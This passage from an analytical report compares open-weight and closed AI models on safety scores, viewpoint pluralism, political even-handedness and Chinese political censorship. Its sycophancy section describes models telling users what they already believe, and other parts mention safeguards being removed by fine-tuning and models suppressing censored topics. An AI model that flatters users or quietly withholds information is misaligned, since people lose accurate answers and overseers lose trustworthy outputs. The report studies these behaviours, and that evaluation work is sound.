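Comparing the overall index scores with models' behaviour would be circular, because the scores already include safety benchmark results in the "current harms" domain. A fairer test compares that domain with the other five, which mostly measure policies, testing and disclosure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on both policies and testing and on current harms. Among the other six companies, there is almost no relationship between the two. Meta does best of the six on policies and testing but gets a D- for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba, which both get a C- despite failing on risk assessment. xAI has published a framework and tests for several dangers, but it fails on current harms. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

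The current-harms grade is an imperfect measure of how models behave because it also covers privacy, military work and publicly reported incidents, and a company with more users will probably have more incidents. One indicator is whether the company prevents fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, which no open-weight developer can guarantee.

Separate tests of the models gave similarly mixed results. xAI's low index score fits its weak safeguards. But FAR.AI also found Google's safeguards far cheaper to break than OpenAI's, although the two companies' index scores are only 0.27 points apart. Google's models differed so much in Gray Swan's cheating test that no single company grade could predict all their results. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks well, despite the company's low index score.

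A company's overall safety effort is a rough guide for buyers, because the most diligent developers tend to make the safest models. It's a poor guide to any particular model or risk, probably because safety work improves the things a company chooses to work on. For example, training agents to ignore planted instructions won't necessarily stop them from helping with dangerous biology.

### Why some developers do less

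Lack of money probably helps explain the difference at smaller companies, but not at the largest ones. Z.ai can't do everything OpenAI does with a safety team that may be little larger than ten people. But Alibaba and Meta are among the world's largest technology companies, and they scored 0.87 and 1.32. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM could also have afforded tampering tests, but all four released models covered by Casper and colleagues without reporting any.

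A second explanation is that developers gain less from safety work on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues argue that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for these models. They note that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This could well explain why developers reported no training against tampering for any of the ten model families. It doesn't explain why tests for dangerous abilities are missing, because an attacker can't undo what the developer learned from a test. Those tests are arguably more useful for an open-weight model, since the developer can't withdraw it later. Refusal training also remains somewhat useful, because many people run the model unaltered.

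Customers may not demand safety either. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Mozilla's finding that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Sometimes customers want fewer restrictions. After its July break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

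But usage figures don't show why people chose a model. Chinese open-weight models are also cheaper and easier to adapt, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which did not cover China, the share of businesses with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Many customers evidently care about safety to some degree, though having a policy doesn't mean they would pay more for a safer model.

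Chinese regulation could also explain part of the gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules require companies to assess security before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of their training data. The rules also cover what models must refuse. Companies that break them can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can lose their licence. But as of June 2026, no binding national rule explicitly addressed frontier risks such as help with weapons. A Chinese company with a small safety team therefore has good reason to focus on what regulators check, including political content, and to leave catastrophic misuse for later.

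Regulation can't be the main cause everywhere, though. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Z.ai scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek, although both are subject to Chinese law. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee now recommends clearer rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses for open models.

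Developers also disagree about who should be responsible. A company that runs a service can hardly deny responsibility for what it does, but one that publishes weights can argue that safety is up to whoever runs them. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an agent receives. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users, who could get them elsewhere. If Stoica is right, a developer that withholds its model gives up a lot for little protection.

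Beliefs about risk seem to matter most in Mistral's case. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI, and neither Chinese law nor a lack of demand for safety in one country can explain that. But beliefs are hard to separate from interests, since a company that would rather not pay for safety has a reason to conclude that others are responsible for it. Sharing responsibility doesn't have to mean doing less, though. OpenAI left some safeguards for gpt-oss to other developers but still tested the worst case itself.

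None of these explanations is enough on its own. Weak returns best explain the lack of tamper-resistant training, while limited budgets, weak legal pressure and beliefs about risk better explain why several companies report no tests for dangerous abilities.

### A framework for open-weight developers

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, so it would not affect small models or most research releases.

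Its central idea is that an ability can be safe enough to offer through a company's service but too dangerous to release in a download. Developers should therefore set stricter limits for open-weight models and judge each model by what a well-funded attacker could turn it into. Before release, they should simulate fine-tuning and other forms of tampering, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with tools already available. A model more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below that level would need only simplified checks.

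The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from altered copies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Release the weights with documentation and watch for reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

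Z.ai followed the yellow route with GLM-5.3. The security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an API, and then Z.ai published the weights. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also covered much of the framework's pre-release work. Under the framework, work continues after release, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face take over some of the checks on users that a closed developer would do itself.

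Nobody enforces these recommendations. Under the framework, developers judge the overall danger, based partly on how well society could cope with misuse, instead of applying a numerical limit to each factor. Two careful companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a less careful one could justify almost any release. The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That is debatable, because a developer can't switch off downloaded copies of a model that behaves dangerously.

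Tse and colleagues say it is unresolved who is responsible when someone alters an open-weight model to cause harm. They point to a partial answer in the European Union's code of practice, under which anyone who changes a model's abilities or risks significantly enough becomes its legal provider.

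## Which models represent more viewpoints

Safety tests don't measure whether a model represents the views of people who disagree with each other. In a test of how many views a model includes in one answer, 1,208 Americans rated answers from eight models, and the open-weight and closed models covered almost the same share of viewpoints. In Anthropic's test of whether a model helps opposing political sides equally well, five closed models each scored more than 20 points higher than the only open-weight one. These results can both be correct because the tests measure different things.

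### How OvertonBench works

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OvertonBench, a test of how many of the reasonable views on a question a model represents in a single answer. Participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and each received three of the 60 questions. Fifteen were about political disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

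For each question, participants first wrote down their own view. They then read the eight models' answers and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used these votes to identify the different views. A clustering program grouped people who had voted alike and chose the number of groups separately for each question, averaging 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

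An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If *W(x)* is the set of viewpoints on question *x*, then for a model *M*:

coverage(*M*, *x*) = (viewpoints in *W(x)* that the answer covers) / (all viewpoints in *W(x)*)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a perfect score is 1.

The question about gun control produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants believed, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, is about 0.66. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini received these scores on this question. None of the other seven models covered any of the viewpoints.

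The weighted and unweighted scores can differ widely. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. The unweighted score is also sensitive to very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, so the 5% group in the gun-control example was about three people, and one person's rating could decide whether an answer covered the group's view.

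### No clear lead for closed models

The table shows the scores after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | Kind | All 60 questions | Weighted by popularity | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
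| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Open-weight models came first and last, with the closed models in between. The three closed models averaged 0.392 and the five open-weight models 0.390. Most differences between individual models are also too small to mean much. On the unweighted score, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average, though DeepSeek V3's lead was significant on the weighted score.

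All eight models did poorly. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, and the models scored a little more than twice that. But satisfying only the largest group each time would give a weighted score of 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the unweighted score rises to 0.687. Someone who read all eight answers would therefore find many more viewpoints than in the best single model's answers, but nearly a third would still be missing.

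The ranking depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. An earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions, ranked o4-mini first overall, probably because all its questions were political. Closed and open-weight models still have almost the same average on each set, with 0.284 for closed and 0.272 for open-weight models on the political questions, and 0.427 and 0.430 on the others.

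Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can count only the viewpoints its participants bring to it. DeepSeek V3's result therefore applies to American views on these 60 questions, and can't be extended to other cultures or to subjects the Chinese state censors. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that studies of this kind measure how much a model covers without examining which topics it leaves out. Two models with the same score could therefore leave out the views of quite different people.

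The original eight models are also old, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested newer ones. Instead of recruiting more people, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated the newer models' answers to the political questions. Based on these predictions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, which is lower than any of the original eight.

These newer scores are much less reliable. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they replaced one model's human ratings with predictions at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in Gemini's predictions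 and second to last in the human ratings.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which closed models did much better than an open-weight one. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing political sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had given both sides equally deep, engaged and well-supported help.

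| Model | Kind | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 97% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 89% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
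| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views nearly as often as Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did. It refused more often than any other model in the test, but its 9% refusal rate is too low to explain most of a gap of about 30 points. Most of its failures must therefore be cases where it answered both requests but gave one side better help.

Anthropic also published seven character traits that it has used in training since early 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers closer to these traits. The traits describe a model that does not write propaganda or target people by ideology, and that explains liberal and conservative positions with equal care. Nobody should be able to tell from its answers which side it is on. It should keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control to itself, respect both traditional and progressive values,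 and not press people to change their minds. The Claude app adds instructions in its system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation.

This is more detail than most developers give. Claude's high scores are consistent with the training having worked but don't prove it, because Anthropic did not compare Claude with a version trained without these traits, and two competitors' models scored slightly higher. Most of the traits also call for restraint, which makes a model look neutral but doesn't by itself add viewpoints to its answers.

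### How far to trust the 66%

Llama 4 was the only open-weight model in the test, so its score can't represent the whole category. Anthropic also tested its own products against competitors' and used its own model as the judge. It published the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test.

Claude ran with its latest system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated to encourage even-handedness. Grok 4 and Llama 4 ran with their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The lack of one could explain some of GPT-5's deficit, although Gemini scored highest without one. System prompts are a weaker explanation for Llama 4's deficit, since it ran with its developer's prompt.

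Judges disagreed most about Llama 4. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 accepted some pairs of responses that Claude had rejected. In some, one response sounded helpful but only described the issue as complex instead of doing the task. In others, both responses were useful but one was better argued. Claude's stricter grading fits Anthropic's definition of even-handedness better, since it requires both responses to have similar depth and evidence. Llama 4's deficit is therefore probably real, but its size depends on how strict the judge is.

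OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests only the company's own closed models. It leaves out OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which would have made a useful comparison. The test uses about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions of each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

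### Why the tests disagree

OvertonBench and Anthropic's test both included Llama 4 Maverick. On OvertonBench it scored 0.384, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.387. On Anthropic's test it scored nearly 30 points below two later Claude models. The later Claude models may have improved, but differences between the tasks could also explain the larger gap.

In Anthropic's test, the user usually chooses the side, which is closer to steerable pluralism. A model that writes equally excellent essays for and against stricter gun laws can get full marks, even if neither essay mentions the other side. In OvertonBench, the user asks an open question and the model decides which views to include. Llama 4 could therefore include an average range of views in answers to open questions but still argue one side less well than the other when asked.

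Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted. They drew on an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which asked Americans to compare models' answers and judge which way they leaned. Across the seven models and 15 political questions that the two studies shared, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. For example, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, but people had judged it the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

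A vague, centrist answer can look neutral because it offends nobody, but people with definite views won't find their own reasons in it. An answer that sets out several positions in detail gives readers more to object to. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. With only seven models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time.

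Two versions of Meta's Llama fit the same pattern. Meta says that Llama 4 gives answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 nevertheless had slightly higher coverage on both sets of questions, so there is no sign here that reducing political lean made Llama represent more people.

### What happens to the variety of answers

Sorensen and colleagues found that models' survey answers became less varied after alignment training, so more alignment work seems to make a model less pluralistic.

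One reply is that post-training combines several views into one answer instead of losing them. Suppose that, before post-training, a model's answers about car-free streets favor broad expansion, exemptions or no change in the same proportions as residents do. The model has perfect distributional pluralism, but each user sees only one of the three positions, so coverage is 0.33. After post-training, the model gives every user the same answer, which explains all three positions. Coverage rises to 1, but the answers no longer vary.

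Post-training will have this effect only if it rewards answers that include several views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues suggested that human feedback might encourage such answers to the extent that users prefer them, and called for more research. There is some sign that users do prefer them. Andrew Hall, who worked on the study of perceived slant, told the Washington Post that people like a model to describe the different arguments.

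The OvertonBench scores suggest that models represent only some of the relevant viewpoints. The average score of 0.39 is well above the 0.169 for a single viewpoint, but far below 1. The study doesn't show whether post-training produced that coverage, because all eight models had been through it. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after post-training. Open-weight developers sometimes publish both versions, so outsiders could make this comparison more easily than with closed models.

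A model can list three positions when it gives advice on car-free streets, but it can't combine views this way in every kind of writing, such as a short story. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured variety in three creative tasks: finding unusual uses for an object, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted every human and model response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar responses lie close together. Coverage is the share of human responses with at least one model response nearby. If people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, lasso cows, make a swing or serve as a belt, and a model suggests only a lasso and a swing, the model covers three of the four responses, missing only the belt.

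The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, these covered 35% of the human responses for unusual uses, 39% for unrelated words and 47% for fan fiction. A second group of people, giving as many responses as the model, covered about 89% on every task. The models did worst on unusual human responses. In fan fiction, for example, they more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

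Part of this narrowness comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage on the unusual-uses task from 0.21 to 0.50. More of the responses then fell outside the range of what people write, so some of the added variety may be useless. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and pooling several models' responses brought diminishing gains.

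Yang and colleagues' results show that ordinary post-trained models can produce much less variety than people in tasks where one answer can't include everything. They didn't test closed models or models before post-training, so their results can't show that open-weight models are narrower than closed ones, or that alignment caused the narrowness.

If post-training makes a model's answers vary less but include more views in each one, further alignment training could make the model better at advising people but worse at simulating a population's opinions. A company that simulates surveys would then have reason to avoid training that would benefit a citizen comparing policies.

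### Agreeing with the user

Models tend to agree with the opinions that users reveal, a tendency called sycophancy. Much of the research on which models represent more viewpoints assumes instead that a model gives everyone roughly the same answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can look pluralistic across a whole population and still tell each person what they already believe. If a conservative and a liberal each heard only their own side's case, a researcher who pooled the two conversations would still find both views well represented.

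*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) found that models' answers covered systematically fewer views when the user revealed a belief. Its test, PluralEval, breaks people's contributions to real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. OvertonBench can't detect this problem because all its participants rated the same answers, which the models wrote without knowing anyone's opinion.

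Sycophancy also complicates tests of political lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six frontier models seemed to adapt their answers to whoever they inferred was asking. A left-leaning score on a standard questionnaire may therefore partly reflect the model's inference that the person asking leans left. The paper recommends that testers vary the asker's identity and report how much the score changes.

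*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that uses pluralistic preferences to reduce sycophancy. Part of its evaluation resembles Anthropic's paired prompts. It uses personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with each conflict told once by each side. A sycophantic model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. Of the methods tested, this one produced that error least often, and it did not make the model excessively critical. A model trained this way would disagree with its users more often, and some of them might prefer one that doesn't.

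### The Washington Post's audit

In June 2026, a widely read Washington Post test seemed to show strong political bias in both closed and open-weight models. The Post asked six models the questions from the study of perceived slant and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

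The 30-word limit makes these figures hard to interpret because it leaves little room for a second viewpoint. A later re-analysis repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed the restrictions one by one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Re-analysis without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
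| Also without the other style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions where one of the two positions has few supporters, such as whether the United States should conquer other countries for resources. A model that rejects conquest isn't showing a left-wing bias in any useful sense. The Post's audit therefore overstated how often people see one-sided answers in normal use.

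Some of the lean remained in the re-analysis, even in answers that took right-leaning arguments seriously. Under stricter scoring by other AI models, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions favoured the left at least slightly, but only 21.1% failed to take right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude, the figures were 29.5% and 0%.

The re-analysis left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only open-weight model from a major developer in the audit. Its 70% figure would probably fall without the word limit, as the other two did, but these results don't show whether it would be closer to GPT-5.5 or to Claude.

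Gemini's results again show that presenting two sides can be very different from representing many views. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, but its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had the lowest predicted coverage on OvertonBench's political questions. These are different model versions, and the coverage prediction depends on an unreliable automated judge. Still, an answer with one argument from the left and one from the right could easily leave out the views of most of the nine or ten groups that OvertonBench finds on a typical political question.

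### Open and closed models in newer tests

The most direct recent comparison comes from the Center for AI Safety. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's benchmark on newer models and added their own test, which gave each model matching requests about 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a more careful critique of particular practices.

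Their test has two parts. One measures whether the tone and framing of the two answers match, and the other whether the answers are helpful. A model needs both, because it could match its tone perfectly by hedging every answer, or be very helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side asked. Four models appeared in both this study and the Post's audit:

| Model | Kind | Even-handedness on Anthropic's benchmark | Average on Phan and colleagues' test | Left-leaning arguments only, in the Post's audit |
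|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 91% | 56.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 90% | 57.2% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 82% | 56.0% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 53% | 48.4% | 40% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight or nine points behind the two best models here on Anthropic's benchmark, a much smaller gap than Llama 4's in 2025. It is level with them on Phan and colleagues' own test, and well ahead of the closed Grok 4.3 on both. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test, so a company's next model won't necessarily score as well as its last. Claude's scores may have continued to rise. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site found no details of how many pairs or which judge Anthropic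 had used. In its own small test, it also found two of the Claude models even-handed on nearly all of 36 pairs.

Open-weight developers' models did not stand out in a Swedish study either. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. Only Grok deviated clearly, on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, although the Post found it to be the most one-sided model. The Swedish study used 77 writing tasks, so it probably gives a better picture of normal use, at least in Sweden.

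A central position doesn't always mean a model is balanced, though. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a well-known political questionnaire to eight open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. These choices strongly affected a model's measured position. In this design, random answers average out at the exact centre, so the smallest models may look moderate only because they hardly respond to the content of the questions.

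*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) found closed models ahead as a group. It tested how well models judge the slant of news articles and write summaries with a chosen slant. The second task tests steerable pluralism, and the open-weight models had particular trouble writing right-leaning summaries. But the open-weight group included small models such as Qwen 3 14B, while the closed group included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models separate political roles more clearly when asked to adopt them, so size could explain much of the difference. The study also seems to count DeepSeek V3.2 as a commercial model, although its weights are public. All the closed models tended to rate articles as more centrist than they were.

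Open-weight models also differ a lot among themselves. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents legally equivalent conflicts between different countries and scores how unequally a model treats them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best score, 2.87, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B the worst, 4.96. Part of gpt-oss-120b's consistency may come from refusing. It often declined both versions of a scenario, which is even-handed but represents neither side.

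None of these studies matches open-weight and closed models by size, date and developer, so none can isolate the effect of releasing the weights. In these studies, closed models were better at arguing opposing sides equally well on request, though mostly when compared with older or smaller open-weight models. They did not consistently represent more views in an answer.

A little training may be enough to remove closed models' advantage in even-handedness. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. The training rewarded balanced framing only when the answer was also helpful, so hedging earned no reward. The model's score on Anthropic's benchmark rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any frontier model they tested. When they instead gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the tone of paired answers matched better,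 but the answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

Anyone with the weights could apply similar training to a larger model. They could also train it to favour one side. Earlier research that Phan and colleagues cite found that a little fine-tuning can move a model to almost any position on the political spectrum.

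## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored about the same when researchers asked them about opposing subjects such as socialism and capitalism. Models differ much more on questions about the Chinese government.

These differences affect any comparison of open-weight and closed models, because Chinese companies make most of the strong open-weight ones. Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. An average over popular open-weight models therefore includes the effects of Chinese political rules, which can be mistaken for effects of releasing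 weights.

### Separating nationality from openness

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. The rules exempt work that offers no service to the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision specifically about publishing weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. But a company that releases the same model it uses in its Chinese service also releases any restrictions it has trained into the weights.

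Comparing open-weight and closed models from both China and the United States helps show whether censorship goes with a model's country of origin or its openness. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie Bot, then a closed service, refused 32% of the time, and DeepSeek's open-weight model refused about 36% of the time. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT models all refused less than 3% of the time.

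The Chinese models also gave some badly wrong answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Weaker technology or different training data could explain some of this, but the gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that political restrictions matter too. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. That is also consistent with political restrictions, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

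### Three forms of censorship

A provider's service can censor political topics by blocking a question or erasing an answer. The model itself can also refuse to answer because its developer trained it to, or answer fluently but repeat the Chinese government's position.

| Form | What the user sees | Where it comes from | Does a downloader inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service block | An error, a blank response or an answer that disappears | The provider's software | No |
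| Learned refusal | A polite refusal, or a change of subject | The weights | Yes |
| Official line | An ordinary-looking answer that favours the government | Mainly the weights, though a provider's instructions can add to it | Yes, as far as it comes from the weights |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. The filters interrupted or overwrote answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The app also returned refusals and party-line answers. Downloading R1 removes the filters but not what the model learned in training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found in both R1 and Qwen3 a pattern of internal activity associated with support for Chinese government positions.

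An audit of R1 suggests that the model omits censored topics from its answers more often than it is blocked from answering. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1 to comment on each one in Chinese. The service returned an error or nothing for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the model's written reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with any of the 20 harmless topics tested.

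The keyword test is crude because an answer can discuss a subject in other words. Qiu and colleagues also tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service, so they couldn't tell whether the weights or a later filter removed the material. Still, an auditor who counted only errors and blank responses would have missed most of the suppression they found.

### Differences between languages and models

CAISI measures censorship by how far a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot's open-weight model agreed with about 26% of those points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A company that tested Kimi only in English could easily miss the problem before offering the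 model to Chinese-speaking customers.

CAISI had earlier found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models in its comparison group. That group included the open-weight gpt-oss, as it had in CAISI's security tests, so the result is better evidence about the developers than about open weights. CAISI added questions between the two evaluations, so Kimi's scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones.

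Newer Chinese models differ more from one another. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested Chinese, American and other models with hundreds of questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash could be openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation of abuses.

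Most models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese, and the effect was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Training data may explain part of this. Waight (2026) found that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that Chinese state media appear in training data. Closed American models can therefore pick up some of the same bias without anyone intending it.

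*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite language pattern. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, and DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suspects that developers deliberately promote Chinese narratives to English speakers. Ten questions are too few to support that, and the Chinese versions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led models to infer a Taiwanese user. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 passed nine of the ten in both languages, so openness alone can't explain DeepSeek's low scores.

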